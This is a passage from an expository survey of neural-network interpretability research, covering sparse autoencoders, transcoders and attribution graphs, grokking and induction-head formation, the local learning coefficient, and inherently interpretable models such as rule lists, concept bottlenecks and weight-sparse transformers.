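In the example with two neurons, the autoencoder can reproduce the activations (1, 0) by giving A a strength of 1. It can also do so by giving A a strength of 1.5 and B and C strengths of 0.5 each, because the contributions of B and C cancel part of A's. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is λ in the first and 2.5λ in the second, so training favours the description that uses A alone.

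Researchers don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should learn. After training, they collect passages of text on which a feature is strongly active and give the feature a label such as "Texas". The labels are often too coarse, and a feature can itself be polysemantic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responds to Michael Jordan but more strongly to the word "synergy".

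The method also depends on theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. The autoencoder produces a list of features even if these assumptions are false, so a readable list does not prove that the model computes with those features.

### Replacing part of the model

An autoencoder shows what a set of activations may stand for, but not how the network got from one set to the next. To study this, researchers use a transcoder, which is similar but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. An MLP is the component that processes each position of the text separately. Since the transcoder uses only a small number of active features to make its prediction, it can stand in for the MLP in a form that people may be able to read.

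Ameisen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the network's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Training minimises

loss = Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* · *w* · *a*)

The first sum runs over the layers, where *y* is the real output of the MLP and *ŷ* is the transcoder's prediction. The second sum runs over all features in all layers, where *a* is a feature's strength, *w* measures the size of everything it writes to the later layers, and *c* is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

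Letting transcoder features write to several layers makes the result easier to read. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all meant roughly "Copenhagen" and passed the signal on. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. However, if the original model does pass the signal along step by step, the simpler picture hides those steps.

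The researchers then build a replacement model, in which the transcoder replaces the MLPs and the attention heads stay unchanged. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly, and small errors grow as they pass through the layers. When studying a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction for the error at each layer. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each head moves from each position, to their values in the original run. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. Ameisen and colleagues make clear that matching outputs do not guarantee that the two models work in the same way.

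### Drawing and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible next tokens, and the corrections for what the transcoder missed, called error nodes. An arrow from one feature to another has a strength of

influence = activation of the source × weight of the connection

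For example, if a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the arrow between them would have a strength of 2. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up exactly to the total input that determines its activation. The researchers can therefore account for all of that input, though some of it may come from error nodes.

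The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning program estimates how much each node matters to the output. It rescales the arrows leading into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, multiplies the sizes along every direct or indirect path from a node to the output, and adds up the results. Then it removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

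The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered. Such decisions make the graph readable but somewhat less objective.

Attribution graphs do not fully meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for a causal chain without gaps. Error nodes have an effect but no known cause. The graphs also do not explain why attention heads attended to particular positions. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

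### Testing a graph by changing the model

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by intervening on the original. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt and record an internal value, then run it on another prompt and substitute the recorded value for the one computed there. If the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, the value plays the causal role shown in the graph. Baeumel and colleagues' digit swaps worked this way. Researchers can also inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation.

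Anthropic's procedure holds part of the network fixed during an intervention, so some of the agreement between graph and model within that part is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features and compared the effects on later features with those the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs had put the effects in exactly the right order. The predictions were good for the next few layers but much worse for later ones. The graphs are therefore useful for tracing which features affect which, but only approximately.

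### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data, and either process would produce "Austin".

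In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of the token "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, and the model apparently used both routes at once.

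The researchers then inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. These results fit a process in which one branch identifies the state and another determines what kind of answer to give.

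For the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues first ran the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for "California" where those for "Texas" had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This is good evidence that the features represent the state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern must carry the relevant information, the model must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the model mistake one thing for another by changing the pattern. The "Texas" features pass all three tests because they are active when the text implies Texas, the answer depends on them, and replacing them makes the model treat Dallas as a city in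 California.

The researchers also inserted features for places that are not US states. This worked too, but they sometimes had to strengthen these features, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a process that normally handles states. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research, describes a similar experiment that changed the operation instead of the place. The model normally completes "the opposite of small is" with "large". When the researchers replaced its representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym", it wrote "little".

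### What the result explains

For a few prompts, the Dallas experiments explain how the model can combine two facts to answer a question. They reveal an intermediate step that does not appear in the output and that scoring the words of the prompt could not have identified. They also support the prediction that if something made the model place a city in the wrong state, the model should name that state's capital.

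Someone could still defend memorisation by supposing that the "California" features happened to trigger a stored sentence about Oakland. A successful test does not eliminate every rival, and researchers have in fact published incompatible mechanisms for the same small network, each of which seemed valid. To choose between such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation *E* as

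log P(observations | *E*) − complexity of *E*

and call it hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. The memorisation account needs a further stored sentence for each new state that works in a swap, so it becomes more complex each time. The two-step account predicts all these results without any additions, which is a good reason to prefer it.

It is less clear how much the two-step route contributed to the original answer. The swap imposed the "California" features on the model, and they may have outweighed the shortcut. The result proves that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not how much the model relied on the shortcut without the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases only as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

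The experiments also do not show why or when the ability arose. A smaller model might fail on the Dallas question because it has not learned that Dallas is in Texas, or because it has learned both of the facts it needs but cannot combine them. Tracing that model could reveal which step is missing, but not why training produced the step in one model and not in the other. A graph of the finished network does not show which training examples led to the "Texas" features, or whether the two-step route formed before or after the shortcut.

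## The view that a capability is explained by how it was learned

Researchers would have to compare checkpoints from the model's training to find out whether the two-step route from Dallas to Austin formed before the shortcut. Some researchers think the most important explanations lie in this training history. They argue that analysing a finished network can establish what a part does now, but only its history shows why the part exists and what produced it.

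Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, made this case in a 2022 essay called "Interpretability creationism". *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the concern that people who study only fully trained models miss abilities as they emerge and misjudge parts left over from earlier stages of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, give an example in *Position*. Some neurons respond to only one of the categories that a network has to distinguish, and researchers hoped that these neurons would make networks easier to understand. Experiments then showed that the neurons harm performance, and researchers who studied training found that this is because they are remnants of an early stage of learning. Someone who examined only the finished network could easily have concluded that these neurons were central to how it works.

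In 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues set out a research programme based on this view, called developmental interpretability. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the study of finished networks to anatomy and this programme to embryology. Researchers in the programme ask how a circuit formed and which other circuits it competed with and replaced. Biderman and colleagues add that an account of a training process applies to every model the process produces, while an analysis of one finished model may hold only for that model.

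Two changes during training can coincide without one causing the other, so a record of training does not by itself explain a capability. The most convincing studies therefore alter the training. Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues noticed that attention heads in one kind of language model suddenly began to link grammatically related words, and that the models then improved on a test of grammar. Suppressing these links during training delayed the improvement.

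### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, continues training for a long time with no visible progress, and then suddenly begins to solve new examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small network during this time.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

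The finished network adds by rotating angles. A clock does the same, except that it adds modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If *w* is the angle for one step, the attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs using a rule from trigonometry:

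cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which has its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On the clock face, 3 scores cos 360° = 1, but 4 scores cos 330° = 0.87, which is close to 1. With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbouring answers would be almost impossible to distinguish.

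Using several dials at once solves this problem. Suppose that each hour is 150 degrees on a second dial. The total for 7 + 8 is then 2,250 degrees, and 3 again scores 1, but 4 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both dials gives the correct answer 2 and gives 4 a score of 0. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five such dials, which they call key frequencies. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answers next to it about −2.

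The evidence for this account is unusually good. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from these scores made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%.

### What happened before the jump

Nanda and colleagues then went back through the training run using two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms, which they defined from their knowledge of the finished circuit. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the rotation circuit begins to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network can answer from memory, and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

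| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | still high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The rotation circuit therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs with no visible effect on the test results, because the memorised answers were still interfering with the network's response to new pairs. Test accuracy jumped only when training removed those answers. Researchers could not have discovered this sequence from the test scores or the finished network.

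However, a serious limitation of the method is that Nanda and colleagues could track the circuit only in retrospect, since they needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. Their history of the ability depends on first having a mechanistic explanation of it, so the developmental approach extends reverse engineering as much as it competes with it.

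### Competition between circuits

The network in this experiment already got every training example right, so it is not obvious why it went on to learn anything else. Nanda and colleagues suspected weight decay, a common training setting that makes every weight shrink slightly at each step. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory. With weight decay, the training program in effect minimises

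total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the decay. A network that is always right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but for that it needs larger weights, which increase the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it achieves high confidence with small weights. Training gradually shifts weight from less efficient circuits to more efficient ones.

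On this theory, grokking happens when a network can solve the training examples either by memorising them or by a general method, and the general method is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used two simple lookup tables in place of real circuits. When they made the general solution less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they let the network learn both solutions equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss, without a delay.

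A memorising circuit has to store something extra for each new training example, but a rotation circuit can already handle new examples. So only memorisation should become less efficient as the training set grows. This means memorising is more efficient than rotation below some critical number of examples.

Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and found that memorising more examples required larger weights to reach the same confidence. In networks that used rotation, the number of examples did not affect the weights required. They also predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on too few examples. It did, and its test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero. This happened at about the same number of examples whatever the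 strength of the weight decay, which the theory also predicted.

Near the critical number, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Of 200 training runs with slightly more examples than the researchers' estimate of this number, at least six ended with a late rise to middling accuracy, such as 83%. The theory allowed this result but did not strictly require it, so it is weaker evidence than the return to memorising, which nobody had reported before.

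The theory explains why this network has a rotation circuit when a table of answers would have fitted its training examples equally well. But Varma and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete. Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, though it usually takes longer. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favors efficient circuits, but more weakly. They also do not know why the general circuit forms more slowly.

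Other networks use rotation too. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that groks modular multiplication by converting it into adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so 2 × 6 equals 3⁵, which is 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric method in a network that receives and produces numbers as images. But the task alone does not determine the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which different training settings led networks to add by a qualitatively different mechanism. This supports the developmental view, because explaining why a network uses one method and not another requires looking at how it was trained.

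### How induction heads form

Researchers have found a similar transition in real language models. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. For instance, once "Dursley", a name of several tokens, has occurred in the opening of *Harry Potter*, the head helps the model complete the name when it appears again. Induction heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so they do not rely on a stored list of words that often go together.

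The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of B contains a record that A came before. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies B. A standard model with one layer cannot do this, because the induction head needs the earlier head's output.

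Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text, by subtracting a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

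Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump there. The models became better at predicting repeated phrases and worse at predicting breaks in a pattern. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", for example, the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The timing is suggestive, but something else could have caused both changes, especially as most of the models saw the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An attention head decides how relevant a position is by using a list of numbers called its key. In the "smeared key" design, the key *k* at position *j* becomes a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

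new *kⱼ* = *s* · *kⱼ* + (1 − *s*) · *kⱼ*₋₁

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. The key at B now contains information about A without relying on an earlier layer. If induction heads produce in-context learning, this change should let one-layer models acquire the ability and might let deeper models acquire it sooner, and both happened. This is much better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed when the mechanism formed, and the time at which the ability appeared changed with it.

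Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They suggested that the same might be true of large models, but their evidence there was mostly correlational.

### Whether other heads take over

In-context learning also means the ability to perform a new task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did with sums. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether this few-shot learning depends on induction heads too, or instead on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, researchers record a head's average activation on prompts with correct examples and insert it into prompts whose example answers have been shuffled. If the model then becomes more likely to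 answer correctly, the head was carrying information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads do both jobs to a degree, so when they removed one type, they kept the strongest heads of the other. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced it little more than removing random heads did. Induction heads mattered more in most of the models on the measure Olsson and colleagues used. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different abilities under the same name.

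Across the checkpoints, many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed their role during training, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the network learn the more complex one. If so, induction heads help explain how few-shot learning arose, even where the finished model hardly needs them for it. The change of role also means that developmental researchers risk crediting an ability to the mechanism that was present when it first appeared and overlooking the one that replaced it.

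The balance between the two types also depends on how developers train the model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied models that start with few layers and gain more during training by duplicating existing ones. In a 3-billion-parameter version, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that already behaved this way early in training. Removing induction heads also reduced few-shot performance more than it did in an ordinary model of the same depth, though function-vector heads remained important. Someone who saw only the finished network would find similar heads repeated across its layers but could not explain why.

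Attention heads, too, are only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in small open models, removing the strongest induction head impaired copying from the prompt, but removing the MLP in the same layer impaired it about as much or more.

### Sudden changes from gradual ones

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why induction heads appear abruptly. They trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences that showed two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, because the network had learned only to choose between the two labels it had just seen, and then jumped to 99.99%.

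Several induction heads formed, and their contributions added up. The strongest head achieved 98% on its own, and the other heads together achieved the same without it. But a sum of many gradual contributions cannot explain the jump, because networks with only one working head in the second layer also improved suddenly.

To find the cause, Singh and colleagues held some of the network's activations at ideal values throughout training, a technique they call clamping, so that the network had to learn only the remaining steps. This let them separate the circuit into three parts. One carries information forward from the previous token, another matches the repeated character to its earlier appearance, and the third copies the label. When the researchers used clamping to supply any two of the parts they tested, the network learned the remaining one smoothly. The jump occurred when it had to learn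 the parts together.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose that the circuit's strength is the product of three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, which all have to grow to 1. When each is at 0.1, the product is only 0.001. At 0.5 it is 0.125, and at 0.9 it is 0.73. The parts also help one another to grow. If the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)², the pressure on *a* to increase is

*bc*(1 − *abc*)

This is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1, and about 0.22 when they are 0.5. Progress is therefore very slow at first and then accelerates.

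If all three numbers are zero, there is no pressure on any of them, even though the loss is high. Mathematicians call this a saddle point, because the surface is flat there but slopes down in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass. The loss can stay nearly level while training is near one saddle point, drop quickly, and then level off again near the next. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Andrew Saxe and colleagues analysed it mathematically in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly, and showed that these networks learn different patterns in the data at different rates. Researchers have not yet established how closely the training of realistic transformers follows this theory.

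Singh and colleagues could also explain changes in the timing of the jump. When they increased the number of different characters, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying. Increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump, but for different reasons, which looking at the induction head as a whole would not have revealed.

### The local learning coefficient

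All these studies began with a known mechanism. Developmental researchers also want to detect changes inside a network without knowing what to look for, and many hope to do so with singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, written λ, which indicates how complex the network's current solution is. Imagine changing the weights slightly in every possible way and keeping only the changes that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the region that these settings occupy. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks approximately as

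*V*(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

leaving aside a factor that changes much more slowly. The coefficient is the exponent λ.

With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the loss stays below ε for any *w* between −√ε and √ε. The width of this region is 2ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near zero, the width is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient is therefore low when the weights can vary a good deal without raising the loss much, and high when many weights need precise values. Two networks with the same number of weights and the same loss can have very different coefficients.

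The theory also suggests why a network might change from one solution to another. For an idealised learner that weighs up all possible settings of the weights after seeing *n* examples, the cost of a solution is roughly

*n* × loss per example + λ log *n*

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 292 and the complex one about 561, where lower is better. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 2,115 and 1,576, so the complex solution is better. Real training adjusts one set of weights step by step, so it need not follow this rule.

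Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate as small transformers trained and found that it changed at the same points as other signs of new internal structure.

George Wang and colleagues calculated versions of the coefficient for individual attention heads in a two-layer transformer. Heads that did the same kind of work had similar curves during training, although the researchers had not specified any kinds of heads in advance. They also found a previously unknown circuit that handles multigrams, common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens between them. This is the best evidence that the coefficient can lead to discoveries, but the estimates take a lot of computation, and researchers have calculated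 them for individual heads only in toy models. In most of the other results, researchers matched changes in the coefficient to events already identified by other means.

### From small networks to large ones

The conditions that produce grokking differ greatly from those used to train large language models. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on fewer than 4,000 examples for 40,000 passes, with strong weight decay. Developers train a large language model on trillions of tokens and use much of the text only once or a few times. Varma and colleagues' theory also assumes a clear gap between a quickly learned, inefficient way of solving the task and a slowly learned, efficient one. They expect language models to have many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, so there may be no single moment at which one replaces another. Researchers have not shown that the quantitative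 results carry over to large language models.

Models learning tasks other than modular arithmetic can also form internal circuits before their performance visibly improves, though the causes may differ. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues studied how language models learn facts and found that the attention circuits for recalling them formed during a plateau, before performance improved rapidly.

The causal experiments are harder to extend to large models because clamping activations or changing the architecture requires training the model again, which is cheap for a two-layer transformer but extremely expensive for a leading commercial model. Even observing how a model learns requires checkpoints from its training, and OpenAI has not released those of GPT-3. Outside researchers can therefore test whether the finished model carries the one correctly, but they cannot find out when it learned to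 or what it did before.

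## The view that models should be built to be explainable

Reverse engineering and the study of training both begin with a network that developers did not design to be understandable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that for decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, developers should train a model that people can read directly.

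Rudin's main argument is that a stand-in model, such as LIME's formula, must be wrong about some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. If the stand-in agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the people who receive it cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

A simple formula can closely match a program's outputs and still misrepresent how the program works. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can match the scores of a program that doesn't. Rudin thinks ProPublica's formula could not establish whether COMPAS depends on race, and that bias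 is much easier to detect in a readable model.

The argument works well against stand-in models but less well against mechanistic explanations, which can leave out details without being false. The short description of the curve-detecting circuit is an example.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS comes from CORELS, a program that searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

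If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this model:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
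- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate on these data as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Defendants can easily check the facts the list relies on. If each of 130 entries on a form had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Rudin rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. The argument mainly concerns structured data, which means tables whose columns each describe something clear, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Rudin's team gained more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

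Rudin's explanation is that many models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. Two people with the same age and record may behave differently, so no model can predict perfectly. A complicated model then has little advantage over a simple one. This effect may be weaker for problems without noise.

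Results on tabular data mostly support Rudin, though not for every simple method. *XNNTab* (2025) compared three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. On one dataset, the best black box scored 0.942, a decision tree 0.844, and logistic regression (which uses a weighted sum of the inputs) 0.476. On the other six, the best interpretable model came within about 0.02 of the best black box or beat it. But that model was usually XNNTab itself, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder and is harder to read than a short list of rules. Readable models can also take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer.

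There is less reason to expect the same of language models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, are competitive with neural networks on tabular data but do worse when the result depends on many inputs in combination. Such combinations are common in language, where the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it. Some of the abilities in question, such as addition, also involve no noise, since 36 + 59 is always 95. Large networks may have many equally good solutions to such a task, but perhaps none that people can easily read.

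Rudin describes a network that classifies photographs by comparing parts of them with prototypes from its training images. It may classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in those images. The final score is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the network is about as accurate as the black box the researchers derived it from. Users can follow the sum exactly, but not how the network calculated that two throats were similar.

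### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, divide the work in a similar way. The first part of the network, *g*, gives a score to each of a list of concepts that people have chosen. The second part, *f*, sees only those scores:

input *x* → concepts *c* = *g*(*x*) → output *y* = *f*(*c*)

For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output might be the severity of arthritis. The training examples have labels for the concepts as well as the output, and a common form of training minimises

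output error + λ × concept error

The second part can be as simple as a weighted sum, which lets a doctor see how the concepts led to the output. If the model wrongly detects a bone spur, the doctor can correct that score and get a new output. Koh and colleagues found that such models could be about as accurate as ordinary networks on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

However, the first part is still a black box, and its scores may not mean what their labels suggest. If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the network can use the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 for "bone spurs" to pass on unrelated information, a problem researchers call leakage.

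A more serious problem for emergent capabilities is that developers have to know the relevant concepts in advance. To build a concept bottleneck model that adds numbers, they might include the concept "the units produce a carry" and label each example by whether it applies. The result would be explainable, but the developers would have supplied much of the procedure themselves. They could not choose concepts in this way for an ability that nobody expected.

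*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models whose training fixes the set of concepts and the method for calculating each concept's contribution to an output. Two training runs still produce different weights, but researchers can explain both models in the same terms. Two ordinary networks of nearly equal accuracy can yield contradictory explanations, in which the same input counts for the output in one network and against it in the other.

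### Weight-sparse transformers

Other methods constrain a network's structure and let training find the features. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt, the softmax linear unit, in which a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. As a result, more neurons each respond to a single concept. But the network can still store other features in the weak activations, which a later rescaling step amplifies. The constraint therefore moved some of the superposition without removing it.

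Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the whole network. This team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They increased the share of zeros gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. (Mixture-of-experts models, which are also called sparse, use only part of the network for each token, but almost all their weights are nonzero.)

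Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark, or closing a list with one bracket or two. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest set of nodes (neurons or similarly small channels) that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The algorithm fixed the nodes it removed at their average activation.

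The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models (models whose weights are mostly nonzero) that had the same loss on their training data. The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for their tasks, since performance fell severely when the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full. One neuron in the first layer responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

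In the circuit for brackets, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05. Gao and colleagues expected from the circuit that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is good evidence that a readable circuit can reveal something about ordinary models too.

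The researchers analysed only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each analysis took about a day. In more complex tasks, nodes often still had several roles.

### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A circuit that performs a task may not be the one that the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, with mixed results on a third. Drori then took a task in which the model follows a male name with "he" and a female name with "she", and changed the right answers to "is" and "when". The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes instead of the roughly 10 needed for the normal task.

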